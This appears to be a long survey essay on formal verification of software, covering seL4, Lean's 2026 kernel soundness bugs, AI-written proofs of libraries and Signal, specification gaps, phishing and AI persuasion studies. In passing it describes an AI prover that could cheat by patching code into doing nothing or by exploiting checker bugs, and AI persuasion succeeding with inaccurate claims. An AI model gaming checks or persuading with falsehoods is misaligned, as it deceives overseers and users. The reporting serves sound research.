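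In *Time Protection* (2019), Qian Ge, Yuval Yarom and colleagues added defences against timing leaks to seL4, separating groups of programs in time as well as in memory. Each group gets its own section of the shared cache and its own copy of the kernel. When the processor switches between groups, the kernel clears the parts of the processor that it cannot divide between them, such as the smallest caches and the record used to predict branches.

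Clearing a cache takes longer if the previous program changed a lot of data, which creates another leak. Suppose clearing takes 10 microseconds after a program sends a 0 by changing little data, and 30 after it sends a 1 by changing a lot. The next program could read the bit from its own start time. The kernel prevents this by making every switch last the same time, say 40 microseconds.

These measures closed most of the channels that the researchers tested on Arm and x86 processors. Some leaks remained because the processors had no instruction for clearing all the relevant state. Nils Wistoff and colleagues later added such an instruction to an open-source RISC-V processor, which removed the leaks they had measured there. Time protection does not hide the delays that occur when processor cores running at the same time compete for the connection to main memory. It also does not help a program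 that reveals a secret through its own response times, like the function that compares passwords character by character. It can stop one group from seeing the traces that Spectre leaves in another group, but it cannot stop an attack within a single group. The seL4 Foundation still excludes timing from the confidentiality theorem, so the defenses against these leaks have been tested but not proved.

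### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, explained in a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, why inspecting a program's source code is not enough. Suppose an attacker changes a C compiler, which is itself written in C, so that it adds a secret password when it compiles the login program and adds both changes when it compiles a compiler. The attacker compiles this version once and then deletes the changes from the source code. Anyone who compiles the clean source with the altered compiler gets another altered compiler.

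A proof about source code is open to the same attack. seL4's binary proof avoids it on some processors by checking the compiled kernel itself, whichever compiler produced it. But the checking tools were also compiled, and an attacker could in principle have modified their compiler to recognise and corrupt them.

David A. Wheeler developed a practical test called diverse double-compiling. An engineer compiles the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated second compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. The engineer also compiles the source with the suspect compiler. If compilation is deterministic and the suspect compiler was really built from that source, the two final programs should be bit-for-bit identical. A match doesn't remove the need for trust altogether, but a hidden change could then have survived only if an attacker had corrupted both compilers in the same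 way.

### The Lean bugs of 2026

The software that checks proofs can also have ordinary bugs. In the proof assistant Lean, a component called the kernel (unrelated to the kernel of an operating system) checks every step of a proof. A soundness bug in the kernel lets somebody prove a false statement, and from the resulting contradiction they can prove any statement, including "this program is secure".

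On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Kumar had produced the proof with AI, and Lean accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan traced the false result to a bug in Lean's kernel. Lean's creator reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the developers proposed a fix within an hour (de Moura, 2026). The corrected release is dated the same day (Lean, 2026).

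The bug affected data types defined in terms of other data types, such as a tree in which each node holds a list of smaller trees. The kernel processes such a type by building a simplified copy. The copy left out parameters that the definition mentions but never uses, so the kernel never checked them, and the false proof contained a meaningless expression there. Lean's normal input system would have rejected the expression, so the exploit sent it directly to the kernel using a metaprogram, a program that runs inside Lean and builds definitions.

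The false proof also passed nanoda, an independently written checker. Nanoda did examine the hidden expression, but a different bug made it accept that kind of invalid expression. Its developers had fixed the bug a week earlier, but the proof was checked with an outdated version. De Moura writes that Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

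This was one of several soundness bugs people found that summer, mostly with AI. The table combines de Moura's account with the release notes for versions 4.32.1, 4.32.2, 4.33.0 and 4.34.0. The Comparator tool checks proofs from people who may be dishonest. It compares the theorem with a separately written statement and rechecks an exported copy of the proof.

| Fixed in | What went wrong | Would another check have caught it? |
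|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1, 22 July | The kernel allowed stray variables in some definitions | Yes, comparator was unaffected |
| 4.32.2, 28 July | The kernel never checked certain unused parameters | Yes, but only with an up-to-date nanoda |
| 4.33.0, 10 August | The kernel overlooked that some types could turn out to be propositions | Yes, nanoda caught it |
| 4.34.0, 14 September | Whether two expressions counted as equal could depend on earlier comparisons | Yes, nanoda caught both known exploits |
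| 4.34.0, 14 September | The kernel skipped a check when it could not tell whether something was a proposition | Probably, with another checker called lean4lean, but nanoda accepted the false proof |
| 4.34.0, 14 September | A counter in Lean's memory management could overflow and corrupt data | Yes, checkers that don't use Lean's runtime were unaffected |

The last flaw was in Lean's runtime, the code that manages memory and performs basic operations for Lean programs. The security company Trail of Bits found another flaw there, which it describes in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). A bug in a function for cutting up text made Lean display a nonsensical proof as correct, although the kernel's logic was sound.

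None of these accounts reports a genuine earlier theorem that failed after the repairs. The false proofs all needed deliberately constructed input, which mathematicians writing ordinary Lean would be very unlikely to produce by accident. But the danger was real for proofs from an untrusted source, including an AI system rewarded for getting them accepted. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) therefore urged organisations that use Lean for security-critical work to recheck their existing proofs with the repaired kernel.

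Lean's developers have since reduced the danger further. In October, they released con-leche, a proof checker that Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision (de Moura, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, 2026). If con-leche runs correctly, it can accept a proof of a contradiction only if set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is contradictory. Mathlib, Lean's 2.5-million-line mathematical library, passes con-leche's check in about 100 seconds. That it passes is good evidence that its theorems never depended on the kernel's mistakes.

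Con-leche could still fail because of a bug in Lean's compiler or runtime, so its developers also had AI translate it into the language Rust and proved that the translation follows the same checking method. A compiler bug would have to affect both versions to let a false proof through both. Wheeler's test of compilers uses the same reasoning.

Mathematicians used several checkers on the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein rechecked all 175,187 of the proof's modules with Lean's kernel. He also ran another checker, nanoda, which found no errors in almost 1.5 million definitions and theorems.

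### Does proof only move trust elsewhere?

Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton have opposed formal verification since 1979, when they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, discussing and reusing its proof. DeMillo and Lipton renewed the attack in a polemic, *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026), after OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematical papers in October 2026. They argue that automated proof hides the need for trust behind "an uninspectable wall of software infrastructure". In their view, readers must trust the AI model, the translation into Lean, the compiler, the operating system and the kernel, and people must still judge whether the formal statement means what they intended. A single undetected contradiction in a shared library could also make every theorem built on it worthless.

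Somebody has to examine the statement that a proof establishes. KRACK got past a correct proof because the proved statement did not rule out the attack. The objection to the promise of "absolute correctness" on Lean's home page is also right, since Lean's kernel accepted false proofs that summer.

Other parts of DeMillo and Lipton's argument are weaker. Nobody needs to trust the AI model that found a proof, because the checker examines the finished proof. They cite OpenAI's withdrawal of several papers as evidence that the whole process is fragile, but Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, reports that the three papers retracted by then, all because of a sign error, had no Lean proof. DeMillo and Lipton also predict that verification of interesting theorems will never reach a clean result, but the seL4 project completed its proof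 in 2009.

DeMillo and Lipton blame "shared architectural blind spots" for nanoda's acceptance of the Collatz disproof. De Moura says there were two unrelated bugs, one of which already had a fix. DeMillo and Lipton's explanation better fits one of the September bugs, because the official kernel and nanoda both accepted the same false proof. Independent checkers therefore help, but they can still make the same mistake.

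Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, argues more narrowly in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that Lean's kernel has too many features built in. Isabelle starts from a few axioms and constructs complicated data types from them outside the kernel, so a mistake in the construction cannot create a contradiction. *Lean4Lean* (2024) had already reported that developers introduced soundness bugs when they extended Lean's kernel for speed. The Collatz exploit used two of these extensions, nested data types and the operation that nanoda mishandled. Paulson acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, though few. He wrote in July that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a false proof that got past a kernel, but nanoda has since done so several times.

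The best reply to the sceptics is that verification makes the part that must be trusted small, explicit and reusable. To rely on seL4's proof, a reviewer has to examine the specification and a short list of assumptions, not the proof's 200,000 lines. Every project can use the same checker, so testing or verifying it benefits them all. Reuse concentrates the risk, as DeMillo and Lipton warn, but it also makes repairs faster. Once a bug in the checker is fixed, a computer can recheck a whole library in minutes, whereas mathematicians would need years to reread thousands of informal proofs. This advantage shrinks as projects grow. De Moura says the current method of using outside checkers doesn't scale to the largest libraries, some of which already exceed 10 million lines.

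A proof that a program never breaks a certain rule always leaves a small amount to be taken on trust. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) works out how much of the logic has to be trusted. Suppose a mathematical theory proves that a program never breaks the rule, but the program does break it. Then some finite run shows the violation, and the theory can confirm that run step by step, so it would prove both that the program is safe and that it isn't. So if the theory is free of contradictions, the program really is safe, at least in the proof's model of the computer. Mathematicians already assume this of their standard theories. The assumption that the model matches a real computer is much more doubtful, as Spectre and Rowhammer showed.

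### Has an attack ever succeeded inside a proof?

A handwritten proof has failed to rule out an attack it was supposed to cover. OCB2, a method for encrypting messages and detecting changes to them, had a published security proof from 2004 and became an international standard. In 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu showed how to forge messages that OCB2 would accept as genuine. Reviewers had missed a mistake in the proof for 14 years, and it was the kind of mistake that proof assistants are designed to catch.

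There is no comparable known case for a machine-checked proof, and none of the failures described here contradicted a theorem that a proof assistant had correctly checked. Logic partly guarantees this, because if a valid theorem rules out an attack under certain assumptions and the attack works, at least one of the assumptions must be false. Defenders of verification could therefore explain away any failure by blaming an assumption.

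It is fairer to judge a verified system by whether its developers had identified the weak point in advance. seL4's developers had said that their theorems did not cover hardware faults or timing, so users with valuable secrets knew to look for other protection. Verdi's developers knew they were trusting the code that wrote to disk, but they had not tested it well enough to find that it could lose data. The WPA2 proof gave users no reason to suspect a flaw in how the key was installed, and the flaw coexisted with the proof for 12 years.

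## Can AI make proof affordable for ordinary software?

Most software has no proof because proofs have needed too much expert work. seL4's proof took about 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of C. In *We have proof automation now*, the cryptography engineer Adam Langley (2026) describes spending whole days on simple proofs and sometimes discovering after many hours that the statement was false. He thinks AI suits this work because once a theorem is stated correctly, it hardly matters what the proof looks like.

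The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) similarly argued in *Prediction* that an AI model does little harm by writing a nonsensical proof, because the proof checker rejects it and the model has to try again. This holds unless the checker has a soundness bug like Lean's. In autumn 2026 two large projects had AI write proofs about software that people already use.

### From a fuzz test to a theorem

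Every proof needs a statement to prove, and most software has no written specification. In October 2026 Anthropic and the verification company Theorem took their statements from existing fuzz tests. Google's OSS-Fuzz project continuously fuzzes open-source software, and each library in it has one or more harnesses, short programs that pass a string of bytes to the library. A fuzzer runs the harness on many strings to check whether any of them causes a crash. The corresponding theorem is that no string causes a crash.

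Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, a critique by fuzzing researchers in Singapore, describe the procedure:

1. A compiler combines the library and the harness into one program for RISC-V, an open processor design. It adds checks that turn an invalid memory access into a crash.
2. A tool combines this program with mathematical models of the processor and of Linux, and generates the theorem. For every input under 64 MB, the program must end normally, however the modelled operating system responds and wherever it places the program's data in memory.
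3. Anthropic's model Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, the theorem is false. Claude then patches the library, the tool generates a theorem about the patched program, and Claude proves that one.

The AI could cheat in the fourth step, because a library that does nothing never crashes. The researchers therefore penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affected, and audited a log of every change.

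Claude completed proofs for 239 harnesses in 123 libraries. The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), and the work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Anthropic is also publishing the theorems that Claude could not prove.

The number of possible inputs each proof covers has more than 150 million digits. A valid proof cannot exist while any bug can still crash the harness, so the theorems can exclude bugs that fuzzers have almost no chance of triggering. Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, some of which needed an input of tens of megabytes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that one was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading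 XML files. The researchers also planted seven bugs, and random testing missed five of them.

However, the theorems cover only the library functions that the harness calls, in the order it calls them. They assume a single thread, so they don't cover errors that occur when two threads change the same data at once. They also apply only to one RISC-V program that contains its own copy of every library it needs, while most people run these libraries on x86 or Arm processors and load the shared parts separately. A bug that Claude patched stays in the original library until its developers accept the patch.

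Most of the theorems also allow any wrong answer that doesn't cause a crash, so they don't rule out most logic bugs of the kind that Anthropic later studied. Some harnesses check more, for example that compressing and then decompressing data returns the original.

### Proving that Signal keeps messages secret

Google DeepMind's project, AlphaProof Code, began with the security properties that users care about. It dealt with libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, report proofs of four properties:

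- **Handshake secrecy:** an eavesdropper cannot learn the key that two devices agree on when they start a conversation.
- **Authentication:** each device is really communicating with the other one.
- **Forward secrecy:** an attacker who steals the current keys cannot read earlier messages.
- **Post-compromise security:** after an attacker loses access to a device, later messages become secret again.

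A simplified example shows how a program can achieve the last two. Suppose a phone encrypts its messages with keys *k*₁, *k*₂, *k*₃ and so on. It computes each key from the previous one with a function that nobody can feasibly reverse, then erases the previous key. A thief who steals *k*₃ cannot compute *k*₂, so the earlier messages stay secret. But the thief can compute *k*₄ and every later key. To prevent this, the two phones regularly exchange new random secrets and mix them into the next key. A thief who no longer has access to either phone doesn't know the new secret and can't compute any key that depends on it. Signal calls its version of this process the Triple Ratchet.

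Cryptographers had long proved such properties for protocol designs, but code that implements a sound design can still reuse a key or skip a check. KRACK exploited a similar gap in Wi-Fi. DeepMind's proofs connect the security properties to the compiled instructions for AArch64, the 64-bit Arm architecture that most phones use. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe the proofs as the first to do this for the unmodified code of a widely used cryptographic protocol.

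People worked with one AI agent to write the specifications in Lean. Other agents then searched for proofs without human help, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, though the company's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives the figure as over three million. To trust the result, people have to review about 26,000 lines containing the specifications and the model of the processor, or about one line for every 250 lines of proof.

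The team also tested the method by putting historical bugs back into the code. A failed proof attempt may mean that the code is wrong, or that the agents did not find a proof that exists. Reintroducing a known bug shows whether the system can recognise when the code is wrong.

According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), DeepMind's proofs cover a small program built to use the libsignal library for conversations between two people, not the whole library. Other uses of the library would need their own theorems, as would the rest of the app, which displays messages and stores them on the phone. Someone who picks up the unlocked phone can read those messages without breaking any encryption.

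### PCs and cryptographic libraries

Most PCs and servers use x86 processors, whose instructions are much harder to model than RISC-V's. Ordinary Linux programs on them also use a standard library, glibc, which does a lot of work before the program's own code starts. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) compares two versions of the routine that checks whether two pieces of text are equal. The simple RISC-V version that Anthropic's programs could use has 14 instructions, while the optimised version that glibc used on the test machine has 316.

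The security companies Zellic and V12 started work in mid-September 2026, and by the end of October they had a proof covering a complete run of such a program. It guarantees that every run that gets past start-up ends in a specified way. The program may still crash during start-up, though the theorem limits what it can do before crashing. The proof assumes one particular processor model and a single thread, among other conditions. It shows that AI-assisted proof can handle the instructions PCs use, but no one has yet shown that it can be done cheaply for 123 libraries.

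Microsoft has applied proof to code that it already distributes. It is gradually rewriting SymCrypt, a cryptographic library that Windows uses, from C into the memory-safe language Rust. A tool called Aeneas translates the Rust code into Lean, where AI agents prove that it follows the published standards. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) includes a small routine that uses two multiplications and a shift, instead of division, to find the remainder after dividing a number by 3,329 (for 5,000, the remainder is 1,671). Lean's automatic methods prove in two lines that, for every input below 6,658, the routine returns the correct remainder and never fails.

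The researchers proved the correctness of 16,700 lines of Rust and found minor flaws in the process. One early component took them about six months. By September 2026, an AI agent could specify, write and verify an entire new algorithm in about a week, followed by a few days of human review. Both the AI and the tools improved during the project, so the researchers don't attribute the whole gain to AI. Their guarantee depends on the Rust compiler and Aeneas being correct, and it doesn't cover leaks through timing or other side channels.

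### What a proved line costs

People often compare projects by lines of proof per line of code. The figure for the compiler CompCert comes from Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). cJSON, a library for reading the JSON data format, is one of the 123 that Anthropic worked on.

| Project | What the proof establishes | Code | Lines of proof per line of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | Compiled programs behave like their source | The compiler | 8 |
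| SymCrypt | The code follows the cryptographic standards | 16,700 lines of Rust | 14 |
| seL4 (2009) | The code follows its specification | 8,700 lines of C | 23 |
| cJSON | The harness never crashes | 391 lines of C | About 1,600 |

Anthropic's proof for cJSON is about 630,000 lines long, although its theorem is the weakest of the four. One reason for the length is that the proof covers machine instructions, including those from other library code in the program. OpenNET says a proof for a program of 18,000 instructions is typically 600,000 lines long, or about 33 lines per instruction. The other reason is that nobody has to read the proof, so Claude had little reason to keep it short. The length of an AI-written proof therefore indicates very little about its cost.

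Computing cost is a better measure, and another project allows a rough estimate. Claude wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a famous result about whole numbers, in 11 days. Anthropic reports that this took 13 million lines of Lean and about six billion output tokens (the fragments of text that a model produces), or roughly 460 tokens per line. At the same rate, the proof for cJSON would have taken 290 million tokens. If a million tokens cost $20, that proof would cost about $5,800, or $15 per line of C, and all 180 million lines of proof would cost about $1.7 million.

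At $200,000 per person-year, seL4's 20 person-years would cost $4 million, or about $460 per line, which would make the AI proof about 30 times cheaper. Both prices are assumed, and proofs about machine code may need more failed attempts per finished line than proofs in mathematics, so the true ratio could be very different. The two theorems aren't equivalent either, because seL4's establishes what the kernel does, while cJSON's establishes only that one test never crashes.

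The saving in experts' time is clearer. category.xyz, a blockchain developer's site, describes a proof that every transaction its system accepts can pay its fees. The proof took four person-weeks by hand in July 2025, and the developers now say they would not be surprised if AI agents could do more than 95% of the work.

### Could the method cover Linux?

If the cost per line stayed at $15 for larger systems, proving Linux would cost about $600 million, assuming it has 40 million lines. Large technology companies could easily afford that together.

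The calculation assumes that verifying Linux is like verifying 100,000 separate copies of cJSON. If effort instead grows with the square of a system's size, as Gernot Heiser of the seL4 project estimates, Linux would take ten billion times as much effort as cJSON and cost around $60 trillion. The real cost depends mainly on how well people can divide Linux into parts that interact by simple rules. Every operation in seL4 has to preserve all of the kernel's invariants, which suggests that a kernel is harder to divide than a collection of libraries. Linux also runs on many processor cores at once and controls thousands of kinds of device, and Anthropic's model of the computer includes neither.

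Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had Claude Opus 5.5 copy the standard Python interpreter into Lean function by function, test each copy against the original and prove theorems about it. The copies cover 16% of the interpreter in 613,318 lines. At that rate, the whole interpreter would take about 3.8 million lines, far fewer than Claude wrote for Fermat's Last Theorem. But progress was uneven. The agents had finished all of the grammar rules and only 10% of the core that runs programs, so the remaining parts may be harder. The theorems also apply only to the copies. Tests on tens of thousands of inputs make it likely that a copy matches the original C function, but they don't prove it.

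The work still exposed 418 apparent bugs in Python, about 55 of which could crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory. So attempting a proof can be worth the money even if nobody finishes it.

Proofs also need repair when software changes. A proof about compiled code applies to one exact sequence of instructions, and a new version of the program or compiler produces a different one. When people wrote proofs by hand, as they did for seL4, repairing them after each change was a large part of the cost. Langley thinks that with enough automation, programmers may need to worry much less about these repairs. Microsoft's experience supports him, since agents now do much of the repair work when SymCrypt's code or the tools change. A project like Linux would need constant repairs, but a company could pay for the computing to do them.

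Extending proof to all software is a different problem, because money for computing doesn't provide the theorems to prove. OSS-Fuzz libraries already had harnesses, Signal had a published protocol with well-studied security goals, and SymCrypt had official standards, but a hospital's booking system has none of these.

### Deciding what to prove

Kleppmann expected that as proofs became easier to produce, the difficulty would move to writing the specification and knowing whether the proved properties are the ones people care about. He still thinks that writing a specification is much quicker than writing a proof by hand. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) make the same point in *The proof is in the spec*, drawing on experience at a verification company. They discuss how the head of Claude Code at Anthropic had a model formalise one of the company's own products, which led to 16 sets of fixes. They accept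 that the bugs were real, but when a model writes both the specification and the proof, somebody still has to check whether the specification is right.

Specifications that look right are often wrong. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audited a benchmark of 161 programming problems used to measure how well AI writes verified code. The benchmark's creators had accepted a reference specification in Lean for each problem, but the audit found that 80 of these specifications were arguably wrong. The problems were small and specialists had written them with care, so larger and vaguer requirements are likely to be harder to specify correctly.

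A specification can also be true but too weak. An AI model converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data always returns the original, for any data under a gigabyte. de Moura presents this as evidence that AI's ability is no longer the barrier. The theorem is short enough for anyone to read, but two functions that do nothing would also satisfy it, because they would return the data unchanged. It also covers only files that the compressor produced, whereas an attacker would send the decompressor a malformed file made by hand. kirancodes reports in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* that fuzzing the program did expose a buffer overflow, but in Lean's unproved runtime. According to OpenNET, Claude has since proved that the version of zlib in Linux follows the published standard, which two functions that do nothing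 could not satisfy.

Lim and colleagues direct the same criticism at the OSS-Fuzz proofs. They give the example of a library that reads data in pieces and keeps track of its position. Suppose it holds 64 bytes, and a program asks for 40 and then for another 40. After the first request only 24 bytes remain, so the library should shorten the second one. By mistake, it compares the request with the total:

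```c
if (wanted > total) wanted = total;  /* should use total - position */
```

Since 40 is less than 64, the library copies all 40 bytes, and the last 16 come from beyond the end of the data. The harness opens the data, reads once and closes it. The position is zero on a first read, so the mistaken check always gives the right answer and the no-crash theorem is true. But any program that reads twice can trigger the bug. The library is invented, but programs normally use such functions to read data in pieces.

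Their solution is a harness that treats its input as a list of instructions, such as "open, read 40, read 40, close". It runs any sequence the library's rules allow and rejects the others, such as one that reads before opening. A proof that this harness never crashes covers every program that uses the library correctly. Such proofs are harder because a sequence can be any length and each call can depend on all the earlier ones. Lim and colleagues have published such harnesses for 29 libraries as a challenge to AI provers.

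These harnesses need a correct list of the library's rules, which AI agents extract from the code and documentation. If the agents wrongly concluded that programs may read only once, the harness would not allow a second read and the bug would go undetected again. The researchers therefore checked the harnesses by hand.

Some software has no authoritative specification to check it against. Andrews and Zhang point out that Python has no precise written definition, and that in practice "Python" means whatever the standard interpreter does. In the same project as its library proofs, Anthropic had Claude write a new interpreter for part of Python and prove that the interpreter follows a formal description of the language. OpenNET reports that the new interpreter agreed with the standard one on 99.95% of 1.7 million random programs, which leaves around 850 with different results. These turned out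 to be known unusual cases, but a person had to decide whether each difference mattered.

Microsoft's researchers make their specifications easier to trust by matching the official standard almost line by line, so that a reviewer can compare the two. They also run the specification on the standard's published test cases and prove facts that should follow from it, such as that decryption reverses encryption. These tests and proofs would catch many of the mistakes that a tired reviewer overlooks.

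The amount of human work would be large but not impossible. If every 1,000 lines of code needed three days of expert review, similar to the few days Microsoft's team spends on a new cryptographic algorithm, a system of 40 million lines would take 120,000 working days, or about 550 person-years. Thousands of people already contribute to Linux, so they could do this over several years. The estimate is optimistic because most of Linux lacks the official standards that cryptographic code has, so somebody would first have to decide what each part should do.

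### A proof needs no list of attacks

Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist at MIT who works on verified systems, argues that a proof has an advantage over other defences because it doesn't require a list of possible attacks. A company that tests its software, filters suspicious input or hires people to break in has to anticipate the methods an attacker might use. A proof shows that the program does what it should on every input, including inputs used in attacks nobody has invented yet.

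The theorem about the sixteen-byte routine, for example, states that the routine writes only to its own 16 bytes and its counter. An attacker therefore can't use it to replace the return address, whether to run injected code or to string together fragments of the existing program (return-oriented programming). The proof mentions neither technique, so programmers could have written it before anyone had thought of return-oriented programming, and it would still have ruled out that attack.

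Böhme's objection that developers may not know every property a system needs still applies. Developers must know what to protect, even if they don't have to list the possible attacks. A full description of correct behaviour can help by excluding harms that its writers never considered. The developers of Google's cropping tool apparently never considered that the saved file might still contain what users had cropped out. If their specification had said that the file must depend only on the part of the picture the user kept, the leak would have violated it and the proof attempt would have failed.

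The same specification would not stop someone from learning about the picture by measuring how long the tool takes to save it, unless it also covered timing. Chlipala's argument applies to every attack that works through behaviour the proof models, which excludes Spectre and Rowhammer because they rely on physical effects the proof leaves out. Defenders still have to consider which physical effects an attacker could measure or cause, but there are far fewer of these than ways to misuse a program's code.

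## Are human weaknesses like software exploits?

A proof can cover every hostile input to a program, but not hostile messages to the people who run it. For example, a clerk may be required to phone a supplier before paying into a new bank account. A fraudster writes in the finance director's name that a deal will collapse within the hour, and the clerk pays without phoning. People who say that humans contain exploits too have cases like this in mind. In software terms, the clerk's readiness to obey an urgent superior is the vulnerability and the message is the exploit.

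In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018), the programmer Wei Dai extends the analogy from rules to values. Machine-learning systems often fail on adversarial examples (inputs altered to mislead them) and in situations unlike their training, and he sees no reason to expect human values to be more robust. He concludes that even a well-meaning AI could corrupt people's values by accident, for example by giving them so much power so quickly that their moral development can't keep up. He also expects people to use AI to manipulate each other deliberately, and thinks attackers will have the advantage because it is easier to measure whether a target's views have changed than to distinguish manipulation from useful information.

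That difficulty is another example of a missing specification. Anyone can tell when the clerk has broken a written rule, but nobody has a comparable rule for what a voter should believe after an argument, and a voter who changes their mind may simply have learned something. Wei Dai's case also rests on a resemblance between brains and machine-learning systems, which experiments can test.

### How often intruders get in through people

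Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), which summarises a yearly report on data breaches, finds a "human element" in 62% of more than 22,000 confirmed breaches from late 2024 to late 2025. This category includes more than attackers tricking people. In the previous year's figures, as the security company DomainTools reproduces them, it included the use of stolen passwords (32%) and mistakes (14%) as well as deception (23%).

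Figures on how intruders first got in are more informative. Intruders exploited a software vulnerability in 31% of cases, up from the year before, and used stolen passwords in 13%. Another 16% began with phishing, messages that trick people into opening a link or giving away a password, and 6% with pretexting, in which the attacker builds trust with an invented story. Together, these two kinds of deception accounted for about 22% of cases, fewer than software vulnerabilities did.

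*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, measured how easily ordinary staff fall for phishing. In 2023, UC San Diego Health sent 19,789 employees a simulated phishing email about once a month for eight months. The share of people fooled depended heavily on the story in the email. A fake notice about an Outlook password fooled 1.8% of recipients, and one about a change in vacation policy fooled 30.8%. In total, 56% of employees clicked at least once.

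The organisation had randomly assigned employees to a control group, who saw only an error page if they clicked, or to one of four kinds of training. On average, the trained groups' failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. People closed more than half of the training pages within ten seconds, so the result is better evidence about training as companies usually deliver it than about whether people can learn.

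Clicking on a phishing email also does not by itself amount to a breach. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 simulated phishing campaigns at a university. Recipients clicked on 12.5% of the emails, but in the campaigns that asked for a password, only 3% of recipients gave one.

### Pictures that mislead machines and people

Experiments with altered images test Wei Dai's comparison most directly. A researcher can alter a picture of a cat so that a neural network mistakes it for a dog but a person still sees a cat. To do this, the researcher computes how each pixel affects the network's answer and changes every pixel slightly in the direction that makes "dog" more likely.

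In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) designed such alterations to fool ten networks at once and showed the pictures to 38 people. Each picture appeared for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then the viewer chose between two answers, such as cat and dog. The alterations were visible, changing brightness by up to 32 steps on a scale of 256.

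People made more mistakes on the altered pictures, but any disturbance might have that effect. To check this, the researchers also added the alteration upside down, which disturbed the pictures just as much but did not fool the networks. People made fewer mistakes on these pictures than on those with the upright alteration. In another test, viewers had to choose between two wrong answers, for example "cat" or "dog" for an aeroplane altered towards "dog". They chose the targeted animal more often than chance. With unlimited time, people generally named the altered pictures correctly.

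*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment of the same design and size, in which the alteration raised the error rate by about 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the upside-down version. The researchers then removed the time limit and made the changes much smaller. Participants saw two versions of one photograph, of an omelette for example, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and said which looked more like a cat. When no pixel had changed by more than 2 brightness steps, people made the predicted choice 52% of the time, and a neural network that had not been used to design the pictures made it 85.3% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the effect was 2 percentage points for people and about 35 for the network.

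Earlier evidence was more disputed. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people can often guess which label a machine will give to a strange image. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* replied that much of this agreement came from superficial features, such as colour, and from having few answers to choose from, and that agreement fell almost to chance under better controls. Veerabadran and colleagues' design avoids much of this problem, because both pictures in a pair come from the same photograph and people choose differently between them when the question changes from "cat" to "truck".

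People therefore share this weakness only slightly. One reason may be that the researchers designed the pictures to fool networks, with no guarantee that they would also fool people. Elsayed and colleagues point out that people with unlimited time might still be highly vulnerable to other images, which nobody can compute without detailed access to a brain.

### Open and hidden persuasion

Arguments are a more natural way to influence people than pixels. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders. In the main experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a neutral conversation did, and AI raised it by 4.6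 points more than the debaters did. None of the 275 people who competed in the first two experiments was measurably more persuasive than the AI.

The AI's advantage came from the number of claims it made, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. When the researchers forced it to write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. Among participants the researchers contacted again, typically ten months later, the persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

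Changing one's mind after hearing 37 claims breaks no rule, so successful persuasion is not in itself an exploit. Accepting false claims as readily as true ones is closer to a vulnerability, because it resembles a program's failure to check its input. The researchers also tested whether persuasion affected behavior by letting participants donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and AI raised it by 21 pence. But it is much easier to persuade someone to give a small amount to a well-known charity than to persuade a clerk to make a payment that violates their instructions.

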